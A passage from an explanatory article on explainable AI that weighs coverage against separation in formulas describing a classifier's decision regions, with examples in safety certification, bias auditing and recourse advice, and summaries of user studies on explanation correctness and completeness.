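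Sampling is fast but becomes unreliable for small regions. For "mid" explanations, 100,000 points took 3.6 seconds and gave an average error of 15%, while ten million points took 97 seconds and reduced the error to 1%. The relative error is roughly 1/√(Np) for N points and a region that fills a small share p of the space. An explanation of the average "strong" size would need about 1.3 billion points for a 1% error, which would take around three and a half hours at the same speed. Ten million points would almost certainly all miss a box that fills one ten-billionth of the space, like the largest box in the ten-input corner. The volume of a single box is easy to calculate exactly, so sampling matters mainly for sloping regions.

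### Which mistake costs more

When software uses a formula to certify a safe region, separation has to be 100%. If c1 means "safe", the rule x1 ≥ 2 is not good enough, because its separation is only 99.7%. Low coverage only makes a controller that follows the formula stop more often than necessary. If the formula describes the unsafe class, coverage has to be 100% instead, because every unsafe input must satisfy the formula.

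In a search for bias, low coverage is more dangerous than a formula that is too general. A set of sufficient conditions might explain 95% of loan refusals by income alone, while the other 5% all depend on the applicant's sex. The formula would give an auditor no reason to examine those refusals. A formula that is too general may raise a false suspicion of bias, but the auditor can test it by changing only an applicant's sex and rerunning the network. To claim that the network never approves women, the auditor needs a proved necessary condition, such as the minimal necessary reasons for Boolean classifiers.

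Advice on changing an outcome needs separation first and coverage second, because low coverage may make the recommended change larger than necessary, but without separation the advice can fail. For example, an applicant at (0, 4, 0) is in c2, wants to reach c1 and can only raise x3. Raising x3 to 8/3 meets the necessary condition 3(x1 + x3) ≥ 2x2, but the applicant stays in c2, because 5x3 is then about 13.3 and must reach 16. Meeting the sufficient condition x1 + x3 ≥ 4 does move the applicant to c1, but it requires x3 = 4 when 3.2 would be enough.

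A correct explanation can also mislead people about what to do. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who learns that cholesterol contributed most to a predicted heart-attack risk. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone will change the prediction, when it would take both lower blood pressure and more exercise. The paper proposes showing which features contributed most together with which changes would alter the prediction, but the idea hasn't yet been tested on users. A sloping inequality has an advantage here over a list of important features because it states how much of one change can replace another.

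### Evidence from user studies

Some of the closest user studies varied properties related to the coverage and separation of a class formula, but none varied coverage and separation themselves. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished soundness ("nothing but the truth") from completeness ("the whole truth"). They gave 17 people explanations of a music recommender. The most sound version described the actual decision trees, and the least sound replaced them with a single-feature rule. More complete versions explained more parts of the system.

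Participants whose explanations were high in both soundness and completeness had three of the four best scores for understanding. Completeness seemed to help more than soundness, and some of the worst scores came from participants given sound but incomplete explanations. But participants given complete but unsound explanations gave the three lowest trust ratings. With only four or five people per group, these results are at most suggestive. Also, a truthful description of a system isn't the same as a formula with high separation.

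*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 200 people. Participants learned to predict a simulated classifier's output from highlighted parts of a curve. The highlighting overlapped with the relevant part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Readers may therefore tolerate small errors, but the study doesn't establish this. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance.

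The choice between boxes and sloping inequalities resembles the comparison in *Rules or Weights?* (2026). People who saw rules predicted a mushroom classifier correctly 78.7% of the time with the rules in view and 63.9% without them. For people who saw feature weights, removing the explanation made no significant difference. On wine data, with no explanation in view, people who had learned from weights did better than those who had learned from rules (72.3% against 63.9%). So rules may suit people who can consult them during the task, while weights may suit people who have to remember them.

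Easy explanations can also mislead. Xuan and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), as evidence that lay people infer information that an explanation doesn't contain, such as the importance of each feature. A reader of "if x1 + x3 ≥ 4, then c1" could similarly assume that all other inputs belong to c2, which is wrong for 45.1% of c1. According to the review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), rule-based explanations also often made people rely more on a system's predictions, including incorrect ones.

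The order in which a long formula is presented may matter as much as its length. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports that people who could open a detailed explanation step by step took in more of it, with about the same mental effort as people who saw a summary. Showing all the detail at once was not consistently better than the summary. The study was about training data explanations, but a union of boxes would be easy to present the same way, starting with the box that covers the most.
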